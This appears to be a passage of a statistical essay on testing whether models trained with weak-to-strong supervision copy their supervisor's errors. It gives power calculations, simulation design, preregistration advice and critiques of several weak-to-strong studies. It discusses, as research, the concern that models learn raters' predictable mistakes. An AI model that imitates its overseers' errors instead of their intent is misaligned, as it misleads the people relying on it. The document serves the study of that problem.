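For the rest, the margin can reflect the stakes, as drug regulators already allow. *Antibacterial Therapies for Patients With an Unmet Medical Need* (2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, accepts a larger non-inferiority margin than usual for some drugs, depending on the type and degree of need. AMR.Solutions' *updated fda qa on antibacterials for unmet medical need* (2025) gives the example of sulbactam-durlobactam, a treatment for pneumonia caused by a hard-to-treat bacterium, which was approved on the basis of a trial with a 20% margin. A drug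 that meets the wider margin must still be better than a hypothetical placebo. Likewise, a margin for imitation has to stay well below the gap for a student that copies everything.

The FDA relaxes the margin because the patients have few other treatments, but a developer who can delay a release or collect better labels doesn't have that justification. High stakes usually call for a smaller margin, which takes more data to test. Lakens suggests that psychologists without a better basis set the margin at the smallest effect their resources let them test reliably. For a developer with 20 divergence items and a 30% baseline, this would be about 36 points, or half of the errors that the reference student avoids. Fitzgerald instead recommends asking independent experts or the people affected what size of effect would matter to them, so that whoever hopes to pass the test doesn't choose the margin.

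## A complete power calculation

In this hypothetical experiment, a team fine-tunes a base model on a smaller model's verdicts about whether answers to science questions are correct. The team plans to repeat the procedure whenever it collects new verdicts, so it wants to know whether the method produces students that copy the supervisor's errors. The inputs are as follows.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
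| Share of items the supervisor gets wrong | 15% |
| Reference student's rate of making the same errors (e) | 30% |
| Smallest copying probability that matters (c) | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation between training runs | 5 points |
| Items per template, and their correlation | 5, and 0.1 |
| Significance level | 5%, one-sided |
| Power | 80% |

The team requires a student to keep nine tenths of its potential gain over the supervisor, which sets the limit on copying. In the copying model, this limit is a gap of 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07, so a student at the limit repeats 37% of the supervisor's errors.

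### The number of runs

A one-sided 5% test has 80% power when the true gap is 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. The variance of the estimated gap can therefore be at most

0.07² / 2.487² = 0.0049 / 6.183 = 0.0007926

With S runs per arm, differences between runs contribute 2 × 0.05² / S = 0.005/S to that variance. Even with unlimited items, S must be at least 0.005 / 0.0007926 = 6.3, so the team needs 7 runs of the student and 7 of the reference student. A t-test has about 79% power with 7 runs per arm, so it needs 8 to reach 80%. With three runs per arm, the smallest gap the team could detect with 80% power is about 10 points.

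Medical researchers face the same limit when they randomize whole clinics or care teams. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for it. The number of people each arm would need if everyone were independent, times the correlation within a team, must be smaller than the number of teams per arm. In the paper's example, a trial with 20 midwifery teams per arm aims to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, which would need 385 independent women per arm. If the correlation is 0.005, the product is 1.9 and the trial is feasible. If it is 0.07, the product is 27, and no number of women from those 20 teams would be enough.

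The check works for training runs too. Detecting a gap of 7 points would take 559 independent answers per arm, and the correlation between answers from one run is 0.0025 / 0.2216, or 0.0113. Multiplying 559 by 0.0113 again gives 6.3.

### The number of items

The team can afford 10 runs per arm. The run term is then 0.0005, which leaves 0.0002926 for noise from the items. One answer from each kind of student has a combined variance of

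0.37 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.4431

Five items per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 1.4, which raises this to 0.6203.

The number of items the team needs depends on how correlated the item noise is across runs in an arm. Averaging ten runs divides the variance of that noise by ten if it is independent across runs, but removes none of it if all the runs share the same noise.

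| Item noise | Divergence items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent across runs | 0.6203 / (10 × 0.0002926) ≈ 212 | 212 / 0.15 ≈ 1,410 |
| Fully shared within each arm | 0.6203 / 0.0002926 ≈ 2,120 | 2,120 / 0.15 ≈ 14,100 |

Real runs fall somewhere between, because items that are hard for one run are often, but not always, hard for another. With a t-test, the lower figure rises from 212 to about 270.

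Both figures also ignore the pairing between the arms, which answer the same items. Suppose all 20 runs would give the same answers except for copied errors, and every student copies the same errors. The arms then differ on 7% of the items, the item variance is 1.4 × (0.07 − 0.0049) = 0.0911, and about 310 divergence items are enough. If each student instead copied a different random tenth of the errors, about 40 items would be enough. The team can't determine from the closed form which of these cases applies.

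### The decision rule

If the team meets its target, the standard error of the gap will be 2.8 points, and 1.645 standard errors will be 4.6 points. The rule then has three outcomes:

- If the estimated gap is above 4.6 points, the team reports that the method causes copying.
- If it is below 2.4 points (7 − 4.6), the team reports that any copying is below the limit. This is the non-inferiority test with a 7-point margin.
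- Anything in between is undecided.

| True gap | Reports copying | Reports copying below the limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 3.5 points | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| 7 points | 80% | 5% | 15% |

In the middle row, a student that copies half the tolerated amount is as likely to be reported for copying as to be cleared. Both reports would be true, because the student does copy, but less than the tolerated amount.

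In the real test, the team would replace the planned standard error with the measured one. If the measured one were larger, the undecided zone would widen.

### Replacing the bounds with a simulation

A simulation can include the agreement between runs that the closed form leaves out. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give a general recipe for language research: write a program that generates data with the assumed effect, apply the planned test to each generated dataset, and count how often the test finds the effect in the right direction. For the team's experiment, the program would look like this:

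```
set the random seed once
found = 0
cleared = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 10 student runs and 10 reference runs,
        each with its own shift in error rate
    draw the templates, and 5 items from each:
        difficulty  = template part + item part
        copyability = template part + item part
    for every run and every item:
        own_error = yes or no, with a chance set by
                    the item's difficulty and the run's shift
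        copied = no
        if the run is a student:
            copied = yes or no, with a chance set by
                     the item's copyability (average c)
        answer = supervisor's error if own_error or copied
    rate of each run = share of items with the supervisor's error
    gap = mean student rate - mean reference rate
    SE  = Multi-Bootstrap over runs and templates
    if gap - 1.645 * SE > 0:     found   = found + 1
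    if gap + 1.645 * SE < 0.07:  cleared = cleared + 1
report found / 10,000 and cleared / 10,000
```

The team would run the program with c = 0, 0.05 and 0.10 to fill in the three rows of the table above, then change the number of items until the power is high enough. The run with c = 0 also tests the program. If that run reports copying much more than 5% of the time, the standard errors are too small and the power figures are too high.

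Before any of this, the team should generate one very large dataset and confirm that it has the intended error rate, spread and correlation. Cutting off probabilities at 0 and 1, for instance, shifts their average. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends starting with this check, and gives the example of a programmer who supplies a variance to a function that expects a standard deviation. A check with a variance of 1 would miss that mistake, because the standard deviation would also be 1.

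The standard error of the estimated power is √(power × (1 − power) / repetitions). With 10,000 repetitions, it is at most 0.5 percentage points. With 200, it is 2.8 points at 80% power, which is too large to choose between 10 and 11 runs. Of the 100 articles that the same paper reviewed, 93 did not mention this error.

Simulation can give a noticeably different answer from a formula. In Brysbaert and Stevens's word-recognition example, the formula gives 83 words for 40 participants, or about 96 after allowing for lost data. When they drew samples from real data, even 100 words gave only 70% power instead of 80%.

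The program's power estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) insist in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* that these inputs come from data independent of the planned experiment. The most useful new input is the agreement between runs, which the team can measure by giving a few reference students a separate development set. Card and colleagues found that this kind of estimate carries over well from the development set to the test set when both come from the same source. Among systems submitted to a reading benchmark, agreement on the development questions correlated at 0.99 with agreement on the test questions.

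### Dividing a budget between runs and items

Let a be the cost of one student run plus one reference run, and b the cost of one divergence item. With fully shared item noise, the team wants to minimize

A/S + B/n, while spending aS + bn

where A is 0.005 and B is 0.6203. An extra dollar spent on runs lowers the variance by A/(aS²), and an extra dollar spent on items lowers it by B/(bn²). If one of these were larger, the team could gain by moving money towards it, so at the best split they are equal:

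n/S = √[(B/A) × (a/b)]

Because of the square root, runs that become 100 times as expensive justify only ten times as many items per run.

Suppose a training run costs $500, and obtaining a checked answer and a supervisor's verdict for one candidate item costs $1. A pair of runs then costs $1,000, and a divergence item costs $1/0.15, or $6.67. The formula gives 136 divergence items for each pair of runs. Every row of the following table reaches 80% power.

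| Runs per arm | Divergence items | Whole test | Cost at $500 per run | Cost at $10,000 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7,930 | 52,800 | $59,800 | $192,800 |
| 8 | 3,700 | 24,700 | $32,700 | $184,700 |
| 10 | 2,120 | 14,100 | $24,100 | $214,100 |
| 12 | 1,650 | 11,000 | $23,000 | $251,000 |
| 15 | 1,350 | 9,000 | $24,000 | $309,000 |
| 20 | 1,140 | 7,600 | $27,600 | $407,600 |

At $500 per run, 12 runs per arm is cheapest. If runs cost 20 times as much, the cheapest number falls only to 8, because near the minimum of 7 it takes a great many more items to make up for one fewer run. If item noise is independent across runs, the team needs fewer runs and fewer items. At $500 per run, the cheapest design then has 9 runs per arm and about 290 divergence items, and costs $10,900.

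The usual rule from clinical trials has the same square root but a different meaning. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives the best number of patients per therapy group as √[(c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ], where c is the cost of a group, s the cost of a patient and ρ the correlation within groups. This number doesn't depend on the budget, because each new group needs its own patients. An imitation test can give the same items to every run, so the team pays for each item once.

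Arms of equal size are normally the most efficient, but *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that unequal arms can be worthwhile when one costs more. If correct labels made a reference run four times as expensive as a student run, the most efficient design would have twice as many students as reference students, by the same square-root argument.

The exact split matters less than the formulas suggest, because at $500 per run, anything from 10 to 15 runs per arm costs within 5% of the minimum. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBenchCAD*, studied a similar trade-off between testing more programs and running more checks on each one, for AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design. For one system, raising the number of checks from 4 to 16 cut the number of programs from 184 to 48 and increased the error of the final estimate by 69%. For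 another, the same change reduced the error by 58%. Variances and costs measured beforehand predicted the direction of the effect in 19 of 20 comparisons.

But measuring those variances in full required two to nearly six times the resources of the evaluation itself, and the tailored designs were no better on average than always running 16 checks. For a single imitation test, a sensible round number of runs is probably good enough.

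### Which input changes the answer most

| Input | Minimum runs if halved | Minimum runs if doubled | Divergence items with 10 runs if halved | Divergence items with 10 runs if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs | 2 | 26 | 93 to 929 | impossible |
| Copying probability that matters | 26 | 2 | impossible | 24 to 239 |
| Reference student's error rate | 5 | 20 | 64 to 643 | impossible |
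| Correlation within templates | 7 | 7 | 182 to 1,818 | 273 to 2,726 |
| Supervisor's error rate | 7 | 7 | 212 to 2,120 | 212 to 2,120 |

The supervisor's error rate affects only the length of the whole test, which doubles if the supervisor errs half as often. The between-run spread and the smallest copying probability have the largest effects. The minimum number of runs depends only on their ratio, so doubling the spread has the same effect as halving the probability. The team chooses the copying probability but has to estimate the spread.

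Ten runs also leave little room for underestimating the spread. If the spread is 6 points instead of 5, the upper figure for divergence items rises from 2,120 to about 8,550. Above 6.3 points, ten runs cannot reach 80% power with any number of items.

A small pilot won't estimate the spread this precisely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, close to the team's assumption, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Those scores are accuracies, not error-copying rates, but if the team's own pilot gave the same interval, the minimum would be anywhere from 2 to 194 runs per arm.

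Candel and van Breukelen recommend a *maximin* design, which is the best design for the worst values the planner considers plausible. If the team thinks the spread could be as high as 7 points, it needs at least 13 runs per arm, and with 16 runs per arm it needs between about 215 and 3,450 divergence items. Any smaller spread then gives more than 80% power. They acknowledge that the worst case may be unlikely and the team may spend resources on precision it doesn't need, but too little power is the worse mistake in a test for imitation.

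### What to fix before seeing results

The calculation holds only if the team carries out the test it planned. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much a result can otherwise depend on the researcher's choices. Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant starting number sways language models, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong effect, no effect, or a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the main outcome, statistical test, decision rule, minimum effect size and exclusions in advance, and disclose what they tried in pilots.

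For this experiment, the measure is the difference in error-copying rates on divergence items, and the margin is 7 points. The plan should also state how the team identifies those items and rechecks the answer key.

The rules for excluding answers need the same precision. Suppose the students repeat the supervisor's error on 33.3% of divergence items and refuse to answer another 10%, while the reference students make the error on 30% and never refuse. Counting refusals as answers that avoid the error gives a gap of 3.3 points. Excluding them raises the students' error rate to 33.3/90, or 37%, and the gap to 7 points.

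Dropping whole runs can do more damage. Without the run that scored 68.7%, the three-seed experiment would have had a standard deviation of 0.14 points instead of 4.4. It is safer to exclude a run only for a fault, such as a crash or corrupted data, that the team can identify without looking at the divergence items.

The stopping rule matters because training runs arrive one at a time. If the team tests for copying after 5 runs per arm and again after 10, each time at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies a standard correction, Pocock's method, to model evaluation. With two equally spaced tests, this method requires a one-sided P value below about 0.03 at each. The correction slightly reduces power but can halve the number of runs when the gap is large. *AdaStop* (2023) uses a related method to decide how many training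 runs a comparison needs, without assuming that the results follow a particular distribution. The team needs a similar correction to stop early and declare the training method free of copying.

The number of comparisons has to include those the team doesn't report. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

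The correction depends on the claim. Suppose the team tests four kinds of supervisor error separately, each with its own divergence items and the same 7-point limit. To report copying if any of the four tests finds it, the team can divide the significance level by four, which raises the minimum from 7 runs per arm to 10. To report that all four kinds are below the limit, every test must pass, so the significance level can stay at 5%. But four independent tests with 80% power would all pass only 41% of the time, even if the method caused no copying. An 80% chance that all four pass requires about 95% power in each test and at least 11 runs per arm.

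A team that trains its own students can register all of this before the first training run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took a similar approach with commercial models. It fixed its datasets, 11 configurations, and parsing and exclusion rules on March 25, 2026, then ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

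## Where false reassurance comes from in practice

Few published comparisons of language models come close to this standard of planning. In 2020 Card and colleagues used their simulation method to estimate how much power earlier comparisons had. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers then used to rank their models. Most of the papers reported no significance test. From how often leading models agreed with one another, Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement that each test set could detect with 80% power. Five of the tasks show the range:

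| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was too small for the test to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and about 51% would have been significant, but only 37% met both conditions. More than a quarter of the significant results therefore came from underpowered tests, and such results tend to overstate the improvement.

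The models in that study are obsolete, but some of the test sets stayed in use. SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive opinions from negative ones, is one of the 22 language tasks in the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments. A test of imitation can use only the items the supervisor gets wrong, so if a supervisor is right on 90% of 1,821 items, 182 divergence items remain. By the earlier calculation for paired answers, 182 items are enough to detect a 10-point gap above a 30% reference rate, but fewer than half the number needed to detect a 5-point gap.

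Studies that relied on human judges were even weaker. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons based on people's ratings of model outputs, taken from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with 100 items and three raters for each, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. A third of the experiments didn't state how many ratings each item received. A test of imitation with human supervisors will also need people to rate outputs, because the experimenter has to find out where people err.

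### What recent papers report

Reporting doesn't seem to have improved much. Chandrahas wrote in July 2026 that evaluation papers still largely report benchmark scores as exact measurements, without error bars. Chandrahas gives no recent count, and the two surveys behind the claim date from 2018 and 2020.

The formal requirements are stricter than the practice. Under the author checklist attached to *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a paper should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the experiments that support its main claims, and state which sources of variation the error bars cover. A paper can meet these requirements and still leave readers unable to judge a claim of no imitation. Error bars that cover only the choice of test items are acceptable if the paper states this, even though they leave out variation between training runs. If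 the absence of imitation is a side finding, it may need no error bars at all.

Three weak-to-strong studies show what a reader has to work with.

| Study | Training runs per setting | Test items | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | not stated | 5,000 chess puzzles and 10,000 images; not stated for language tasks or chat preferences | spread across tasks, for some results |
| EleutherAI | not stated | not stated | P values across 21 datasets |
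| *Trust Functions* | not stated | public test sets, including one of 500 mathematics problems | a P value for each comparison with the reference student |

Burns and colleagues list the 22 datasets for the language tasks in their 2023 experiments, but for confidentiality they replaced the names in their plots with numbers in random order. As a result, nobody outside the team can match a curve to its test set and work out the curve's standard error.

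On chess, variation between training runs can add much more uncertainty than the limited number of puzzles. If a supervisor gets half of the 5,000 puzzles wrong, the standard error of an error-copying rate from sampling puzzles is at most 1 percentage point. But if that rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across training runs, the difference between one student and one reference student has a standard error of at least 7 points. A claim about one student on one task is more vulnerable to this variation than the paper's main finding that students beat their supervisors, which held across many model sizes and nearly all tasks.

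Even a printed error bar can be ambiguous. When Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, they reported an average PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108 with the confidence loss, but they didn't define the second number in the caption. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26 if that number is a standard error, and from 0.00 to 0.09 if it is a standard deviation across 22 tasks.

### A null result as the definition of success

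*Trust Functions* reports significance tests throughout, but the way it uses them makes success easier to claim with a small sample. A trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether each of the supervisor's labels is correct. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores, and a reference student trains on the same number of correct labels. The paper calls the result "near-lossless" if an exact paired test finds no significant difference between the two students.

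By this definition 9 of the 21 comparisons were near-lossless. In another 5 the student was significantly better than the reference student, and in 7 it was significantly worse. In competition mathematics, the dividing line fell between almost identical results:

| Student's deficit | P value | Near-lossless? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 0.105 | yes |
| 0.8 points | 0.102 | yes |
| 0.9 points | 0.012 | no |
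| 1.0 point | 0.041 | no |

On multiple-choice questions, a deficit of 0.3 points counted as near-lossless for two students and as a significant loss for a third. With a smaller test set, more of these students would probably have counted as near-lossless.

The first row of the table also shows that the label can hide a loss of nearly a quarter of the available improvement. A one-sided P value of 0.105 means that the deficit is about 1.25 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.64 points and the 95% interval extends to a deficit of 2 points. Training on correct labels had raised the reference student's score by 8.5 points.

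The test is one-sided, but its direction depends on which student came out ahead, so it has about a 10% chance of finding a difference when none exists. This makes the near-lossless label slightly harder to get than it looks. A non-inferiority test with a margin fixed in advance would have properly supported the claim, and several of these students might well have passed one.

The mathematics scores average five evaluation runs of one trained student, rather than results from five students. Even a convincing result here would be weak evidence about imitation. In most of the experiments, 95% to 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, so the student saw few errors it could have copied.

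### What 21 datasets can detect

EleutherAI was more careful with its null result. The team used two open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which the supervisor, student and reference student were all nearly perfect. On those four, the supervisor made too few errors for any method to make a difference.

The confidence loss won on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets, with P values of 0.135 from a one-sided paired t-test and 0.079 from a Wilcoxon test. The t-test result corresponds roughly to an average improvement of 1.13 standard errors, or a quarter of the standard deviation between datasets. With 21 datasets, the t-test had 80% power only if the true average improvement was at least about 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice as large. Detecting a true improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation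 with the same power would take about 100 datasets. The post doesn't state the standard deviation, so a reader can't convert these figures into points of PGR.

A simpler test gives a different answer. The sign test ignores the size of each difference and asks how often 21 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 16 heads:

(20,349 + 5,985 + 1,330 + 210 + 21 + 1) / 2,097,152 = 0.013

The three tests disagree because they measure different things. The t-test assesses the average improvement, which a few large losses can cancel. The sign test counts only wins and losses. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, and its P value implies that the five losses had an average rank of about 15 out of 21, where 11 would be the middle, so the losses tended to be larger than the gains. In an invented example, the method gains 2 points on each of 16 datasets and loses 3.8 on each of the other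 five. The average gain is 0.6 points, and the t-test gives a P value of about 0.14, while the sign test gives 0.013.

The sign test probably doesn't provide strong evidence for the confidence loss. Anyone who picks this test after seeing 16 wins has picked the most favourable of three, and the confidence loss was itself the best of three modified losses that EleutherAI tried. Multiplying the test's p-value by three for the choice of loss gives 0.04, and multiplying by three again for the choice of test gives 0.12. The datasets also aren't fully independent, because two are versions of the same science questions, with and without supporting text. EleutherAI still seems right to call its evidence weak.

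EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, because none of the interventions in its post helped consistently. But a comparison across 21 datasets would miss an average improvement of half a standard deviation more than a quarter of the time, so not finding one is weak evidence for this idea. EleutherAI also warns that larger models may behave differently, and in the 2023 experiments the confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

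### Choosing with the answer key

An experimenter who uses correct labels to decide which student to report can also make that student look better than it is. The most direct case is using them to choose when to stop training. On the 2023 language tasks, stopping at the best point according to correct labels gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method.

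When an experimenter picks the checkpoint with the lowest measured error-copying rate, part of its advantage is real, since an earlier checkpoint may have copied less, but the rest is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all copy equally often, and the experimenter tests each on 100 divergence items. If 11% of the answers differ between any two checkpoints, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 3.6 points below the true rate on average. A student with a true gap of 7 points, the limit in the worked example, would then appear to have a gap of about 3.4. The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of divergence items and measuring it on another.

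Using the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training, as EleutherAI did, has the opposite bias. It favours the checkpoint that best predicts the supervisor, so it may overstate how much a student copies. For a safety test, overstating copying is better than understating it.

Testing many methods makes it more likely that an ineffective one will appear to work. Burns and colleagues acknowledge checking results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. They also list attempts that failed, including dropout, stronger weight decay, weight averaging and rephrased inputs. If a team tries ten methods that do nothing and tests each at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that appears to reduce copying.

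As a safeguard, the team kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. The confidence loss had its largest effect with GPT-4 as the student, raising the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Repeated checking on smaller models can't easily explain such a large effect on a held-out model.

The confidence loss also depends on correct labels, though less obviously. It turns the student's own probabilities into yes-or-no targets, with a threshold set so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits the experiment, because Burns and colleagues had used correct labels to balance the datasets. But if a grader approves too many answers, a student trained on the assumption that half are right would undo some of that error without understanding what the grader intended. Burns and colleagues found that the balancing usually mattered little but made a significant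 difference in a few settings. For unbalanced tasks, they advise estimating the proportion from the supervisor's own predictions, which would bring the grader's bias back in.

*Trust Functions* has a milder version of the problem. For its chess results, it tested each model with three settings for generating moves and reported the best accuracy. It did this for every student, including the reference student, so much of the bias should cancel in the comparison.

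### Errors that more data cannot cure

More items and training runs narrow the interval around the gap an experiment measures, but they don't help if a developer later faces a different gap.

Burns and colleagues use the term **imitation saliency** for their concern that future models will imitate people's judgements more easily than today's students imitate a small model's. A student that cannot predict its supervisor's errors cannot copy them, even if its training rewards copying. Suppose the reference student's error rate is 30%, and another student can predict a fifth of its supervisor's errors and copies all of those. The gap is then 14 points. If a later student can predict four fifths of the errors and copies all of those, its gap will be 56 points. Even a perfectly precise test of the earlier student would measure only the 14-point gap.

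The same concern applies to methods that failed. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from several techniques that keep a student from fitting its labels too closely, but they note that their students were bad at fitting the supervisor's labels anyway. Such techniques could matter more for students that fit those labels well. A null result for the techniques may therefore not hold for those students, just as a null result for imitation may not.

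One useful check is to train a separate copy of the student to predict, from the question alone, which items the supervisor gets wrong. If the copy fails, the ordinary student's low rate of copying those errors shows only that they were hard to predict. If the copy succeeds and the ordinary student still avoids the errors, that is much better evidence that it follows intent. Burns and colleagues propose a more realistic check, in which people with limited knowledge, such as third-grade pupils, supervise the strongest current models.

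**Pretraining leakage.** Students may resist a supervisor's errors because they have already seen the right answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions much like the simple science questions in one task. If a future model knows something that it worked out itself and no person has written down, that knowledge may be harder to draw out, and the model may resist the supervisor's error less.

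Suppose a student copies 5% of errors where pretraining supplied the answer and 40% where it didn't. If nine tenths of the test cases were of the first kind, the average copying rate would be 8.5%. The relevant figure for a developer who wants the model to judge new research would be 40%.

Burns and colleagues tested part of this concern with images. They trained simple classifiers on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The simple classifiers used features from two newer networks that had been trained without classification labels.

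| Network behind the student | Student's accuracy | Reference student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining. But these results only measure accuracy, so a PGR of 42% doesn't show whether the student fell short because it copied the supervisor's errors or for some other reason.

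**Test items unlike those of concern.** An average score can hide failure on the items that matter. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average across the full range of test puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A developer runs the same risk by testing a student on questions that people can check and then using it on questions that they can't.

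The trust functions also performed worse when the task changed. One trained on a large set of exam questions identified correct labels on other multiple-choice tests with an average AUROC of 0.92. The figure was 0.56, barely better than guessing, for one trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions.

Even the chess answer key is less reliable than it looks. *Trust Functions* used a chess engine to examine moves that the filter trusted but the key marked wrong. About two thirds of them led to a forced win, and many were stronger than the move in the key. A student that repeats one of these winning moves hasn't copied a mistake. The proportion is probably lower among all of a supervisor's supposed errors, because the filter had selected the moves that were examined.

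### Two readings of the 2023 results

Close readers of the 2023 paper still disagree about whether it is good news. They argue both sides in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, beneath the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. The discussion began with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that people who rate a model's outputs make regular, predictable errors, and that the model will learn them.

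One commenter thought the experiments were evidence against treating this problem as obviously fatal, because stronger students did better and repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors even though the supervisor's labels were just as bad.

Another analysis estimated where the students' mistakes came from, using numbers read roughly off the published charts. The supervisor was right on about 60% of items. The student agreed with it on about 90% of those and about 70% of the rest. So the student alone was wrong on 6% of all items, and both were wrong on 28%. On this account, 28 of the student's 34 percentage points of error came from learning the supervisor's mistakes, which was already the main obstacle to better performance.

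A third commenter pointed out that this calculation wrongly assumes the student would have made no mistakes on those items without the supervisor's influence. A reference student would surely have got some of them wrong, but we can't tell how many from the published charts.

The reference student's overall accuracy does set a limit, however. It can't make more errors on the divergence items than it makes in total, so

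e ≤ (1 − R) / (1 − W)

where R is its accuracy and W the supervisor's. On a subset of the language tasks, models trained on correct labels averaged 82%. If that figure applied here, e could be at most 0.18 / 0.40, or 45%. The student repeated about 70% of the supervisor's errors, so the imitation gap would be at least 25 points.

| Where the reference student's errors fall | e | Imitation gap | Additional errors per 100 test items |
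|---|---|---|---|
| All on divergence items | 45% | 25 points | 10 |
| Two thirds on divergence items | 30% | 40 points | 16 |
| Evenly over all items | 18% | 52 points | 21 |

These inputs come from different charts and sets of tasks, so the table is only a rough guide, but they are fairly consistent with each other. A student with these rates would be right 66% of the time and have a PGR of 27%, close to the median of about 25% that Burns and colleagues report for their smallest supervisor and largest student.

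If the numbers are roughly correct, each side is partly right. The student beats its supervisor by 6 points, but in every 100 items it also makes 10 to 21 errors that the reference student would have avoided. The first row is the least certain evidence of copying, because the student got 10% of ordinary items wrong where the reference student would get none wrong. This suggests that bad labels had damaged the student more generally.

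The commenters also disagreed about an image-labelling experiment with deliberately biased errors. Accuracy stayed near 90% while the correct label was slightly more common than the wrong one, and fell to about 50% when the two were equally common. One commenter concluded that a model gives whichever label is most common for a kind of image, so wrong labels do little harm until they become the most common. Another replied that accuracy had started to fall earlier than this explanation predicts. If the explanation is even partly right, a test with a supervisor who misjudges 40% of confident wrong answers could show almost no copying, while a supervisor who misjudges 60% of them could produce a student that misjudges nearly all of them.

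The most useful missing measurement is the reference student's error rate on the supervisor's errors at each student size. If the imitation gap shrinks as students grow, the optimistic reading is right about the trend; otherwise, larger students may only be more capable. The control student trained on random errors would then help distinguish copying from general damage. Repeating both measurements with more labels, and with errors the student can easily predict, would test whether the result is likely to last.

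The first of these needs no new training. Burns and colleagues already trained the reference students and saved the supervisor's verdicts on the language test items, so anyone with those files could calculate the gap.
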